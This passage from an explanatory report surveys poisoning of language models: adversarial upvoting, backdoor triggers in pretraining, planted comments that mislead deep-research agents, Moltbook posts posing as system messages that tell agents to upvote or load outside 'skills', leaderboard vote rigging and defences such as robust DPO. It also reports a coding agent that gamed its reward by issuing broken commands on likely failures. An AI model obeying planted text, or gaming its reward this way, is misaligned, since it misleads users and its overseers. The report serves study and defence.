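This equals 0.25 when the answers are equally likely and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. Downvotes on the true answer add the same amount again. An attacker who gets each answer half the time therefore needs about one twenty-fifth as many prompts as one who gets the false answer 1% or 99% of the time.

When a user orders a model to repeat a sentence, as users did with Tay, it complies nearly every time, so upvoting the result teaches the model very little. A user who asks a plain question instead may never get the false answer to upvote.

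The prompts worked roughly as intended. Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, gave the false answer 47% of the time, and Zephyr, which is the same size, included it in 68% of its replies. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time, but the researchers did not train it, so that figure shows only that a much stronger model will also vary its answers on request.

The main experiments used Zephyr, trained with KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 200 came from the attack and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The model was then asked to choose between two statements about an invented animal, one of which treated it as real. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question in the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who checked only that score would have missed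 the attack.

False financial news was also easy to plant by this measure. The original model chose the false headline 34% of the time, and the attack raised this to about 81%. With only 100 false examples among 10,000 clean ones, the rate was still 73%. The researchers argue that the high baseline makes their result conservative, since the attack had to overcome a noisy starting point. But the high baseline could equally have made the attack easier, because the original model only weakly favored the true headline.

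### Choosing a falsehood and stating one

Most of these tests closely resemble the training. In training, the attacker's prompts give the model two statements, and the model is rewarded for producing the false one. The test also gives it two statements and records which one it picks. A model could do badly on this test without ever bringing up the false claim when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The attack was much weaker on open questions. In nine combinations with up to 2,000 attack examples, the model kept giving its original answers about both the invented animals and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attack, it repeated the false claim in 16% of its answers, but an attacker who can supply half of all feedback already nearly controls the system.

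The researchers also tested what would happen if the attacker could put false answers to plain questions directly into the training data. The table compares the results for false claims.

| Training method | How the false examples got in | False examples | False claim chosen from two | False claim in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Direct insertion | 200 of 2,000 | 97% | 93% |
| KTO | Prompts and votes | 200 of 2,000 | 65% | No visible effect |
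| KTO | Prompts and votes | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |
| DPO | Prompts and votes | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

Inserting 200 examples affected open answers far more than obtaining 5,000 through prompts and votes. An ordinary user can reward the false answer only in an artificial context, and most of what the model learns there evidently doesn't carry over to other contexts.

Insecure code was the exception. The researchers rewarded code that didn't check whether a website was genuine, a flaw that would let an eavesdropper intercept the data. When 200 of 2,000 examples were attacks, the model wrote code with this flaw in 60% of its answers to open requests. The researchers suggest that votes can shift a model between behaviors it already has more easily than teach it a new fact.

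If that is right, adversarial upvoting of offensive text may resemble the coding attack more than the invented-animal attack, because a chatbot's original training data contains plenty of abuse. But safety training suppresses abuse much more strongly than careless code. None of the attacks in *LLM Hypnosis* had to overcome a refusal, so the study does not measure how many votes that would take.

The attack also works under DPO, which learns from pairs of replies. The study describes the effects as comparable to those under KTO, but it reports 11% for DPO and 65% for KTO. The wording leaves unclear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the original model, but either is far below 65%. This suggests that the choice of training method matters a great deal.

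*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) gives a possible reason. In its experiments, 10% of the training pairs taught models to express hostility to AI whenever a prompt touched on it. After training with DPO, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% of the time on a Qwen model. The models had learned the false preference, but it only partly affected what they wrote. Because DPO only compares the two replies in a pair, a model can satisfy it by making the rejected reply less likely, even if the preferred one remains unlikely.

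However, DPO is not reliably safe. Fu and colleagues found increases of more than 60 percentage points in some models after poisoning only 3% of the pairs, though the attacker in their study wrote the replies.

The MIT researchers also simulated the vote records. They assembled the dataset of prompts, replies and votes themselves, with no live feedback button and no limit on how much one account could contribute. A real operator might notice one user casting 200 votes on nearly identical prompts. The researchers told major providers about the attack, but commercial systems may have defences that outsiders cannot test.

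### How far honest feedback dilutes the attack

The study's strongest evidence against dilution is the 73% figure, which came with only one false example in a hundred. The MIT researchers conclude that the number of false examples matters more than their share. They connect this with a result from pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns from huge collections of text.

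Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

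Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. This kind of training is closer to how companies use feedback, but the models learned by imitating example answers rather than from votes.

When trolls upvote an insult in ordinary conversation, honest votes on replies to the same question counteract the attack. Dilution depends on this competition. As in the backdoor attacks on preference data, a trigger also avoids it, because clean text never contains the trigger.

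The MIT experiment did not test this kind of competition. Its 10,000 clean examples came from a general collection of feedback, and the researchers suggest that most of it had no bearing on the false headlines. The experiment shows that honest votes about unrelated subjects, such as recipes, do not protect a model from false votes about the stock market, but it does not show how well honest votes about the stock market would have worked.

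An attacker's influence depends heavily on how many honest people vote on the same subject. Suppose a chatbot sends 300 million replies a month and 0.1% of them get an honest vote, the rate at which Meta AI's users leave hearts. That makes 300,000 honest votes across all subjects. If one reply in a million concerns a certain small company, those replies get about 0.3 honest votes a month, and an attacker with 100 votes casts nearly all the votes on them. If 1% of replies concern football, they get 3,000 honest votes, and the attacker's 100 votes make up about 3% of the total on that subject.

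The result from pretraining probably carries over to votes when the attacker uses a secret trigger or targets an obscure subject, but probably not when the attacker tries to make a chatbot abusive to everyone, because the false votes must then compete with many honest ones. Earlier experiments support this. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25% of the comparisons, and the drift in Kloft and Laskov's filter depended on the attacker's share. Rando and Tramèr found that even with a trigger, the share of false preferences seemed to matter more than their number when the generator learned from the votes through a reward model. Nobody has repeated the pretraining experiment with real votes at different scales.

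Clean data can even strengthen an attack under some conditions. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for prompts without the name, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

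They explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the task of continuing a sequence, and training tends to attribute the influence to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the likely cause. In their simplified model, the fraction of the German habit that the second copy picks up is

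1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

where *P* is the number of poisoned examples and *N* the number of clean ones. The similarity *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned examples except for the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists attributing a change to the task and to the trigger. With *P* = 5,000 and the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, the fraction is about 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 closely matching examples, and stays at 3% if the clean examples are unrelated.

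Clarke and colleagues also found the effect without hidden signals in numbers. They trained a model to give outdated bird names to users called Michael, which could make it answer those users' other questions like someone in the nineteenth century. With 600 such examples, it did so at most 10% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which users with other names got modern bird names raised the rate to 72%.

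These experiments used two small language models and did not involve votes. In the German experiment, the effect vanished when the researchers removed the names, and it needed about 500 poisoned examples even with plenty of clean data. The results are a reason to distrust dilution as a defence against hidden triggers. They also mean that an operator who tests suspicious records by training a model only on them could wrongly conclude that the records are safe.

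Data from honest users may help more if it arrives after an attack. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A company that keeps training its model on feedback from honest users might get some of this repair without extra work, as long as the attacker stops voting.

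### Which companies train on users' reactions

Several companies have said publicly that they use people's votes or behaviour in training. They differ widely in how quickly one person's vote can affect other people.

| Product | What it learns from | Speed of updates |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Thumbs up and down | Five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year |
| Meta AI | Heart reactions | One to two days of training per version; no public release schedule |
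| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to its work | As often as every five hours |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours per training step |

The first two rows describe what OpenAI and Meta reported in 2025, and either company may have changed its methods since. Replika also says it uses votes to adjust its model, and Chai had trained reward models on users' behaviour by 2023.

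Cursor is the clearest case of training on live use. It released a new version of Tab, its code-suggestion tool, in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor described its method for Composer in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. In live tests of Composer, users kept 2.3% more of its edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages. Cursor's product page still listed training on live use in August 2026.

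These gains give other companies a reason to copy the method, but releasing versions quickly makes it harder to recover from a bad one. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise that its flattering update was a mistake. At Composer's fastest pace, OpenAI would have released nine or ten more versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before, and would then have had to work out which version was the last good one.

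Composer's engineers test each version before release, but the agent has still found gaps in their reward by trial and error. Besides the agent's excessive questions, Jackson and colleagues describe a problem caused by discarding records of commands that did not work. The agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded record could not count against it. The engineers fixed this by treating broken commands as failures. An operator who discards suspicious votes should watch for similar side effects, since the model then learns nothing from those conversations, including what it did wrong.

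Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and kinds of work. These could suit their users better, but each would learn from fewer people, so one disgruntled employee could provide a much larger share of the feedback than one person could in a product with millions of users.

For some tasks, companies can train models without users' votes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when fixed rules score a model's answers, there are no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. Such rules can check a mathematical answer or whether a program passes a test, but they can't reliably determine whether a joke is funny or a reply is tactful. A social chatbot is therefore most likely to depend on its users' votes for those qualities.

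### No confirmed attack so far

As of December 2026, no well-documented public case shows hostile users changing a deployed language model through their votes. OpenAI does not attribute the GPT-4o episode to attackers. Meta's researchers found some adversarial feedback in their data but describe no organised campaign, and Cursor's published accounts of unwanted behaviour involve flaws in its reward. The closest confirmed cases are older and involve other systems. For example, spammers falsely reported their own mail to Gmail as legitimate.

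The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. Companies keep their vote records private, so outsiders cannot look for coordinated accounts as researchers did on Digg. A successful attack on an obscure subject might affect a few hundred conversations a month and look like an ordinary mistake. OpenAI did not catch a change in tone across its whole product until after release, even though some of its testers had sensed it.

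An operator who suspected an attack could investigate it more conclusively than anyone could with Tay, by training the same model with and without the suspect accounts' votes and comparing how the two versions answer questions on the subject. If, across repeated runs, the unwanted behaviour appeared only in the version trained on those votes, the votes would be the likely cause. The operator still could not tell from the votes alone whether the people who cast them meant harm.

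## Generators that draw on platform posts, 2025 to 2026

Retraining a model without the suspect votes helps only if those votes changed the model. Many chatbots and search tools also read material while they answer, such as the thread they are replying to, web search results or notes saved from earlier conversations. This doesn't change the model's weights, but anyone who can write that material may be able to change the system's output.

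### Reading and learning

A model that learned a false claim about a restaurant in training may repeat it to anyone who asks, even without web access, while a model that found the claim in a forum comment repeats it only as long as that comment keeps turning up in its searches. This difference affects how fast an attack works, how long it lasts and how an operator can repair the damage.

| Where the bad text is | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | Repair |
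|---|---|---|---|
| A post or web page the system reads | As soon as the system retrieves it | While the system can still find it | Remove or block the page |
| A stored memory | When the system next loads that memory | Until someone deletes it | Delete the entry and any notes based on it |
| Training data | After the next training cycle | Until later training changes the weights enough | Restore an older version or retrain |

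Even Cursor's two-hour training cycle is slow compared with a chatbot that reads a post seconds after someone publishes it. Finding posts through search takes longer than reading them directly, because a search engine has to index the page first.

People often call planted posts "poisoning", although the system does not train on them. They are closer to indirect prompt injection, except that a planted post may contain a false claim rather than an instruction.

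A planted post can also end up in training data. The Polish news report *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje* (Spider's Web, 2026) notes that OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit that lets it train models on the site's posts. So a chatbot could read a false post this month, and a later model could still learn it after the author has deleted it.

### Grok's instructions and its users' posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers in public when people tag it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on X four days later and blamed a software update made late on 7 July, not the underlying language model. According to xAI, the update added obsolete instructions to the ones Grok received with each post, and they stayed active for about 16 hours.

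Some of those instructions told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people. Others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. xAI said the instructions about tone and context made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

xAI's error made Grok vulnerable, and users' posts then supplied some of the extremism. The posts alone are unlikely to explain the offensive replies, because X had plenty of extremist threads before 7 July. The instructions about political correctness, however, could have made Grok more offensive even in a harmless thread. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experiment, but it did not publish the results or say how many of the offensive replies followed extremist posts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much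 each cause contributed.

xAI's explanation does not involve votes or retraining. The company switched off Grok's public replies, removed the old code and changed the instructions. If Grok had learned the extremism from users, as many people believed Tay had, those changes would have left it in the weights.

Within days, the newly released Grok 4 sometimes answered "Hitler" when people asked for its surname. xAI said that the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about the MechaHitler episode. Grok's earlier output had become source material for its later output through users who were mostly mocking it. xAI again changed Grok's instructions. Grok's best-known later scandal, over sexualised images of real people in early 2026, had a different cause, since users asked for those images directly.

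### How one comment reaches many answers

A deep-research agent breaks a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that these searches often return the same few pages, and that anyone can add text to some of them, so running many searches may not protect an agent from a single bad page.

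The three Cornell Tech researchers asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users write the content. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that came up most often. They then intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added about 13 words recommending something that doesn't exist, such as an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin. This let them simulate a planted comment without putting false information on the real web. The chance that a report names the invented product or business is

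P(report names it) = P(agent receives the altered text) × P(report names it, given that the agent received the text)

| Agent | Received the altered text | Named the invention after receiving it | Named it, out of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of reports that cited the text as 38% to 51%. In the detailed results, this range is the middle column, so the attack's overall success rate was lower, at 22% to 37%. That rate is still high, given that the attacker wrote one sentence on one page without knowing what the user would ask.

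In that test the agents saw only the short extract shown under each search result, so the 13 planted words made up a large part of it. The researchers also tried whole Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of up to three pages per topic. The planted text was then at most 4% of everything the agent retrieved, yet when agents received it, 30% to 53% of their reports named the invented business. Honest comments on the same page did not weaken the attack much, perhaps because the commenters had no reason to contradict a claim about a business nobody had heard of.

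Plausibility seems to matter more. When given the text, STORM always recommended an invented roadside assistance service and never recommended an invented cryptocurrency investment, though each topic had only a handful of trials. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the attack may work less well on newer models. Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on commercial agents without planting false text on the live web, but they counted those agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% of those by OpenAI Deep Research, so exposure depends heavily on how a company designs its system.

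Sellers were already trying something similar. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a Reddit group about biohacking say that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments have covertly spammed it to get their posts into chatbots' answers. In response, Zhang and colleagues ran a further test on 460 questions about supplements and similar substances. The planted text reached the agent 99 times, and 46 reports (10% of the total) mentioned a nonexistent compound.

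The simplest defence is to exclude user-written sites. The researchers say that this makes reports worse, although the average quality score in their test fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue, reasonably, that the score barely reflects the loss of first-hand experience, which is what people want when they consult Reddit about cancelling a subscription. Filtering out odd language did not help. Such filters discard text that a language model rates as improbable, and the planted sentences were more fluent than genuine comments, so a filter would have removed the genuine comments first.

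### The Reddit group and the rabies story

In June 2026 a group of pranksters had a similar effect on a real search engine. The Reddit group r/poisonai, created that January, posts absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Its members have claimed that blue whales are orange and that bricks grow into houses when watered. According to Spider's Web, their most popular false claim was that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. They supported it with fake obituaries and screenshots, and dozens of commenters treated the death as real.

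DuckDuckGo, a search engine known for privacy, then told users that President Donald Trump had died on 7 June of rabies caught from Vance. The answer came from Search Assist, which DuckDuckGo says scans the web for relevant content and generates a brief answer from it. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reports that the models behind the company's AI tools come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Because Search Assist draws on web content, DuckDuckGo could correct the answer without changing those models. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* dates the case to 25 June and records the company's reply that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". Two days later Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, reported that DuckDuckGo had fixed the answer.

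Reports disagree about where the answer came from. *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, from Tom's Guide, says that the tool used Reddit as its source. But the AI Incident Database records two other citations, a false article from WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report about an Ohio man who really had died of rabies. Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel, while Spider's Web says the site was impersonating a local broadcaster. The citations suggest that the story passed from Reddit to WKNA49 and then to DuckDuckGo. The joke looked obvious among other jokes on Reddit but was harder to recognise when presented as local news.

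The question in the published screenshot, "when did trump die of rabies", is also a leading one. Such a search favours pages that use those words, and few accurate pages would. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) says the tool gave the same answer to people who asked whether the president was dead. That would be more serious, because someone who had never heard the joke might ask that question.

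Antipov reports that the AI search tool of Brave, a browser company, repeated the story of Vance's death, as DuckDuckGo's had. A Brave spokesperson replied that no search engine, with or without AI, is an oracle of truth and that users should check the sources. Checking would have helped here, because the ABC article did not mention Trump.

AdNews says the group had 46,000 followers by August, but an attacker doesn't need that many. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes a reporter who got ChatGPT to repeat a claim he had planted about himself. In both cases, hardly anyone else had written about the subject, and the same scarcity also helped the attackers who planted search suggestions in 2017.

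Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group "is clearly satire". That is a sensible rule for human readers, who can see the group's name and its other posts, but it gives little protection to a search tool that receives a single sentence without that context.

### Whether upvotes mattered

The evidence on AI search concerns text, and neither the Cornell experiments nor the rabies episode shows that upvotes changed what a system retrieved. Zhang and colleagues changed only the wording of pages. They put their text at the end, the worst place for an attacker, and note that automated upvotes would move a comment toward the top. A higher position could matter a good deal when an agent reads only part of a page. Co-STORM keeps 1,000 words of combined text at each turn of its research, and the median Reddit thread in the test was about that long, so it may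 never read the last comment.

Upvotes might also help a thread rank higher in an ordinary search, or draw more votes from honest users through herding. The researchers could test the first possibility in their simulator by moving the same sentence up and down the page. In the rabies case, if the tool relied on WKNA49, votes on Reddit could have affected the answer only indirectly, perhaps by making the story popular enough for someone to copy it.

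### Moltbook, where agents read and vote

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. AI agents write the posts and vote on them, and by late February more than 1.5 million agents were registered. People set up the agents, write files that describe their personalities and rules, and can also post through the agents' accounts. One analysis estimated that humans influenced most of the active accounts, so the site is a poor guide to what agents do on their own. It better shows what people will try when machines can read their posts and act on them.

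For *When Agents Talk*, Cheong, Davis and colleagues (2026) collected 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days and classified them with a language model, which marked 18.28% as harmful.

| Category | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, such as false authority or pressure to obey | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Toxic, such as insults and hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords | 3,378 | 1.48% |
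| Harmful, but with no category recorded | 513 | 0.22% |

Most of the headline figure comes from the manipulation category, which is the least reliable. The researchers checked about 400 posts by hand, disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and warn that the model may have flagged too many posts. Toxic and malicious posts together make up about 5%. The 1.48% figure for malicious posts is more reliable because a security specialist also reviewed the posts in that category. At that rate, an agent that read 100 randomly chosen posts would have a 77% chance of encountering at least one malicious post.

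A few accounts wrote many of the harmful posts. On 31 January two accounts, probably run by one person, published 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them in one minute. The next largest burst was 1,018 posts in a minute. If the model flagged all of this spam as harmful, these two accounts wrote about a sixth of the harmful posts in the study. Moltbook later added a test for new posts that was meant to keep humans out, but people could get around it.

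Some of the spam solicited votes. The larger campaign offered "Karma for Karma", referring to the site's popularity score. The smaller one, with 1,884 posts, imitated hidden system messages telling agents to upvote and follow. Another post presented three upvotes as an urgent task and included a command that would cast them using the reading agent's credentials. Such commands can multiply votes without creating fake accounts. The votes would come from established agents whose owners were unaware, so limits based on an account's age or record would work less well.

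A few obedient agents could have made a visible difference, because even among posts with more than 50 comments, most of the topics that Cheong and colleagues identified averaged fewer than ten upvotes per post. The study is good evidence that people tried to manipulate votes on Moltbook, but it did not measure how many agents obeyed or whether the extra votes moved any post up the site's rankings.

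If they did succeed, the votes would have influenced agents without any training. The site's rankings help determine which posts agents see, and an agent that reads a post may act on it or write something similar, which other agents then read. This feedback loop resembles the one in a generator trained on votes, except that it changes what the agents read.

### What agents keep

Many of Moltbook's agents can also save what they read in a memory file that carries over from one session to the next. Memory was the most common subject among the heavily discussed posts. One malicious post contained instructions for agents to download a file of new "skills" from an unknown website into a folder that they load again later. An agent that did so would keep following the file after the post disappeared. Cheong and colleagues documented such posts but did not check whether agents followed the instructions.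 The Cornell experiment measured retention on a small scale, within a single task. Once Co-STORM cited the planted text at any point in its research, the text stayed in its notes and could reach the final report.

The risk grows when several users or agents share a memory. One person's false statement can reach people who never saw where it came from, and an agent may give it more weight because it looks like the system's own record. If the agent writes summaries based on the false entry, deleting the entry does not remove the summaries. An operator can limit the damage by keeping each user's memories separate, recording the source and date of every entry, and requiring approval before anything from a public site enters the shared store. The source records let the operator find and delete everything that came from a bad source.

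## Defences for models trained on votes, 2024 to 2026

Once a model has trained on a false vote, removing the vote's effect is much harder than deleting a false entry from an agent's memory. Operators therefore have good reason to make false votes harder to cast or to screen them out before training. Researchers have also developed training methods that tolerate some false votes, and testing before release may catch a corrupted model.

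### Making votes expensive

The best measurements of these defences come from simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site scores each model from these votes, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other. The votes only rank the models, but they have the same form as the preference data that companies train on.

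An attacker who wants to promote one model must first recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple classifiers on the words that 22 models used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised most of the models with more than 95% accuracy. They then added false votes to a copy of the leaderboard's records, which held about 1.7 million real votes. Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 false votes. The hardest, moving the third model down to fourth, took 3,125.

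The attacker also has to send a great many prompts, because the target rarely comes up. Moving the fifth model to first place took 3,127 votes but about 206,000 prompts. Huang and colleagues estimate the price of an attack as

cost = (actions / cap per account) × price of an account + actions × price of an action + cost of the classifier

where an action is a prompt or a vote. With no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total is about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier.

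Each defence raises one part of this cost. Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, and a rate limit forces the attacker to use more of them. If each account could send 20 prompts a day, an attacker with 100 accounts would need 103 days to send 206,000. CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, raise the price of each action. The site could also ignore votes on previously used prompts, which would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.20 per prompt, or about $99,000 for the 45,000 prompts needed to move the second model to first place.

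The last estimate is probably too high, because an attacker may not need a new classifier each time. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to tell 25 models apart, and it was right 79% of the time on prompts that were not in its training data. That was accurate enough for their simulated attack to work.

When Huang and colleagues reported in August 2024 that Chatbot Arena's rankings could be manipulated, the site already had bot detection and rate limits, and it discarded votes on answers that revealed a model's name. The researchers worked with its operators on further defences, including logins and CAPTCHAs. As of January 2025, the operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings.

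These measures also affect honest users. People may ask different questions once they have to log in, which would change what the votes measure. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the rate limit on normal use, for example the median, but a limit at the median would restrict the most active half of honest users. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that no such defence can stop an attacker with enough money to hire real people.

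A company that trains a single chatbot on votes has a harder problem than Chatbot Arena. Its attackers don't have to recognise the model or wait for it to appear, because every reply comes from the model they want to change. In the fifth model's example, that would cut the number of prompts needed from 206,000 to about 3,100, so a rate limit would have to be about 66 times stricter to cause the same delay.

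### Looking for unusual voters

An operator can also look for people who vote strangely. Huang and colleagues propose calculating how improbable a person's votes would be if they had typical tastes. The site flags the person if fewer than 1% of simulated honest voters look as unusual. Even if the simulation is accurate, this wrongly flags about one honest voter in a hundred, and those with uncommon tastes would run a higher risk.

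The test detected attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but missed those who copied the public ranking instead. The site could catch this second group by publishing slightly false scores, so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Adding more noise to the scores made these attackers easier to detect but made the published ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues tested three defences, two of them against a more efficient attack that they designed. Chatbot Arena calculates all its scores together, so a vote between two other models can affect the target's position, and this attack uses every comparison. When the attacker knew which models were answering, 20,000 false votes raised a target by about ten places on average. The simpler attack, voting only when the target appeared, raised it about four places.

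| Defence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend anyone who gives the same response 100 times in a row | Removed 80% of the simpler attack's gain | Attackers can vary their responses |
| Flag voters with unusual preferences | Detected some attacks well | Adding ordinary votes cut detection to 20% and the attacker's gain by less than 15% |
| Discard votes against a strong favourite | Reduced the more efficient attack's gain to six or seven places | Also discards honest votes for the underdog |

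The last defence doesn't depend on who cast a vote, so it still works if the attacker has many accounts. In its strictest version, the site discarded every vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on its past record. The more efficient attack still worked fairly well because many of its votes looked plausible individually.

### Screening feedback before training

A chatbot's operator has more evidence for judging a vote than a ranking site does, because the operator can compare the vote with the conversation that led to it. *LLM Hypnosis* does not test any defences, but its attack depends on prompts that already contain the false answer. An operator could therefore discard votes on replies that mostly repeat the user's own words. This would also discard votes from honest users who paste in a letter and ask for corrections, since they too get back mostly their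 own text. The rule would not discard upvotes on a coded insult that the chatbot produced without the user supplying the words.

Operators can also have trusted people judge some of the replies that users vote on. With BlenderBot, a small set of judgements from paid raters was more useful than a much larger number of users' votes. Operators can use the raters' judgements to decide which accounts to trust, but only after checking several votes from each account. Suppose an honest user agrees with the raters 75% of the time, roughly the rate in Meta's data, and a troll agrees 25% of the time. If the operator bans anyone who agrees on no more than half the votes checked, checking ten votes per account would catch 98% of trolls and wrongly ban 8% of honest users. Checking 20 votes would reduce the share of honest users banned to 1.4%.

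Most people vote too rarely to build a useful record, so an operator would have to leave their votes unchecked or give them little weight. The influence limiter and DSybil, which base trust on past ratings, make newcomers wait for influence because they have no record yet. A record is also poor protection against somebody who votes honestly about everything except one company.

When Meta's researchers tested user records on real votes, removing BlenderBot users with poor records improved the reward model only slightly. In the SafetyMix simulations, similar methods failed against trolls who labelled subtle abuse as safe, and that behaviour is the closest match to adversarial upvoting.

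An operator can also limit how votes are used. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, reports that models trained to predict thumbs up were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to the useful clarifying question before it, so the models scored long answers above questions. They also scored flattery highly, because people tended to vote at the end of a conversation, and their scores could reflect how pleased the user already was instead of the quality of the latest reply.

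After a failed experiment, the developers used the vote predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for training. This is safer than training directly on votes because the other scores also affect the ranking, but false votes could still influence which reply wins. In *Best-of-Venom*, repeatedly training on the highest-ranked replies was enough to spread a planted message when the reward model strongly favoured it.

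### Correcting for random errors

Screening will miss some false votes, so several research groups have changed the training formula to tolerate them. A theorem in *ROPO* (2024) gives the damage to ordinary DPO, the method that trains a generator directly on pairs of replies. If people prefer one reply with probability *P*, and a share η of all votes are reversed at random, DPO learns the probability

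*P* + (1 − 2*P*)η

If the true preference is 90% and 20% of votes are reversed at random, the model learns a preference of 74%. Random errors weaken the model's preferences but do not reverse them as long as η, the share of votes reversed, is below one half.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, cancel this effect. Let L(*a*, *b*) be the ordinary DPO loss when the records show that *a* beat *b*, and let ε be the share of reversed votes. Their loss is

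L(robust) = [(1 − ε) L(*a*, *b*) − ε L(*b*, *a*)] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term subtracts what the reversed votes are expected to contribute. The formula's average over correct and reversed votes equals the loss that clean votes would have given. The formula assumes that every vote has the same chance ε of being wrong, that errors are random, and that ε is known and below one half. At one half, the votes contain no information and the denominator is zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation error rates between 5% and 20%.

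The correction makes training more sensitive to chance, so it needs more data. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, reaching the same accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many votes.

| Share of false votes (ε) | Weight on the recorded vote | Weight on its reverse | Votes needed compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 times |
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 times |
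| 40% | 3 | −2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 100 times |

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the formula by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. They reversed 40% of 10,000 preferences at random. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88 out of 1, while the robust version reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. A similar correction to a reward model raised the score after PPO training from 0.78 to 0.94. For a dataset of real conversations, where nobody knew the error rate, they tried several values of ε, and 10% worked best.

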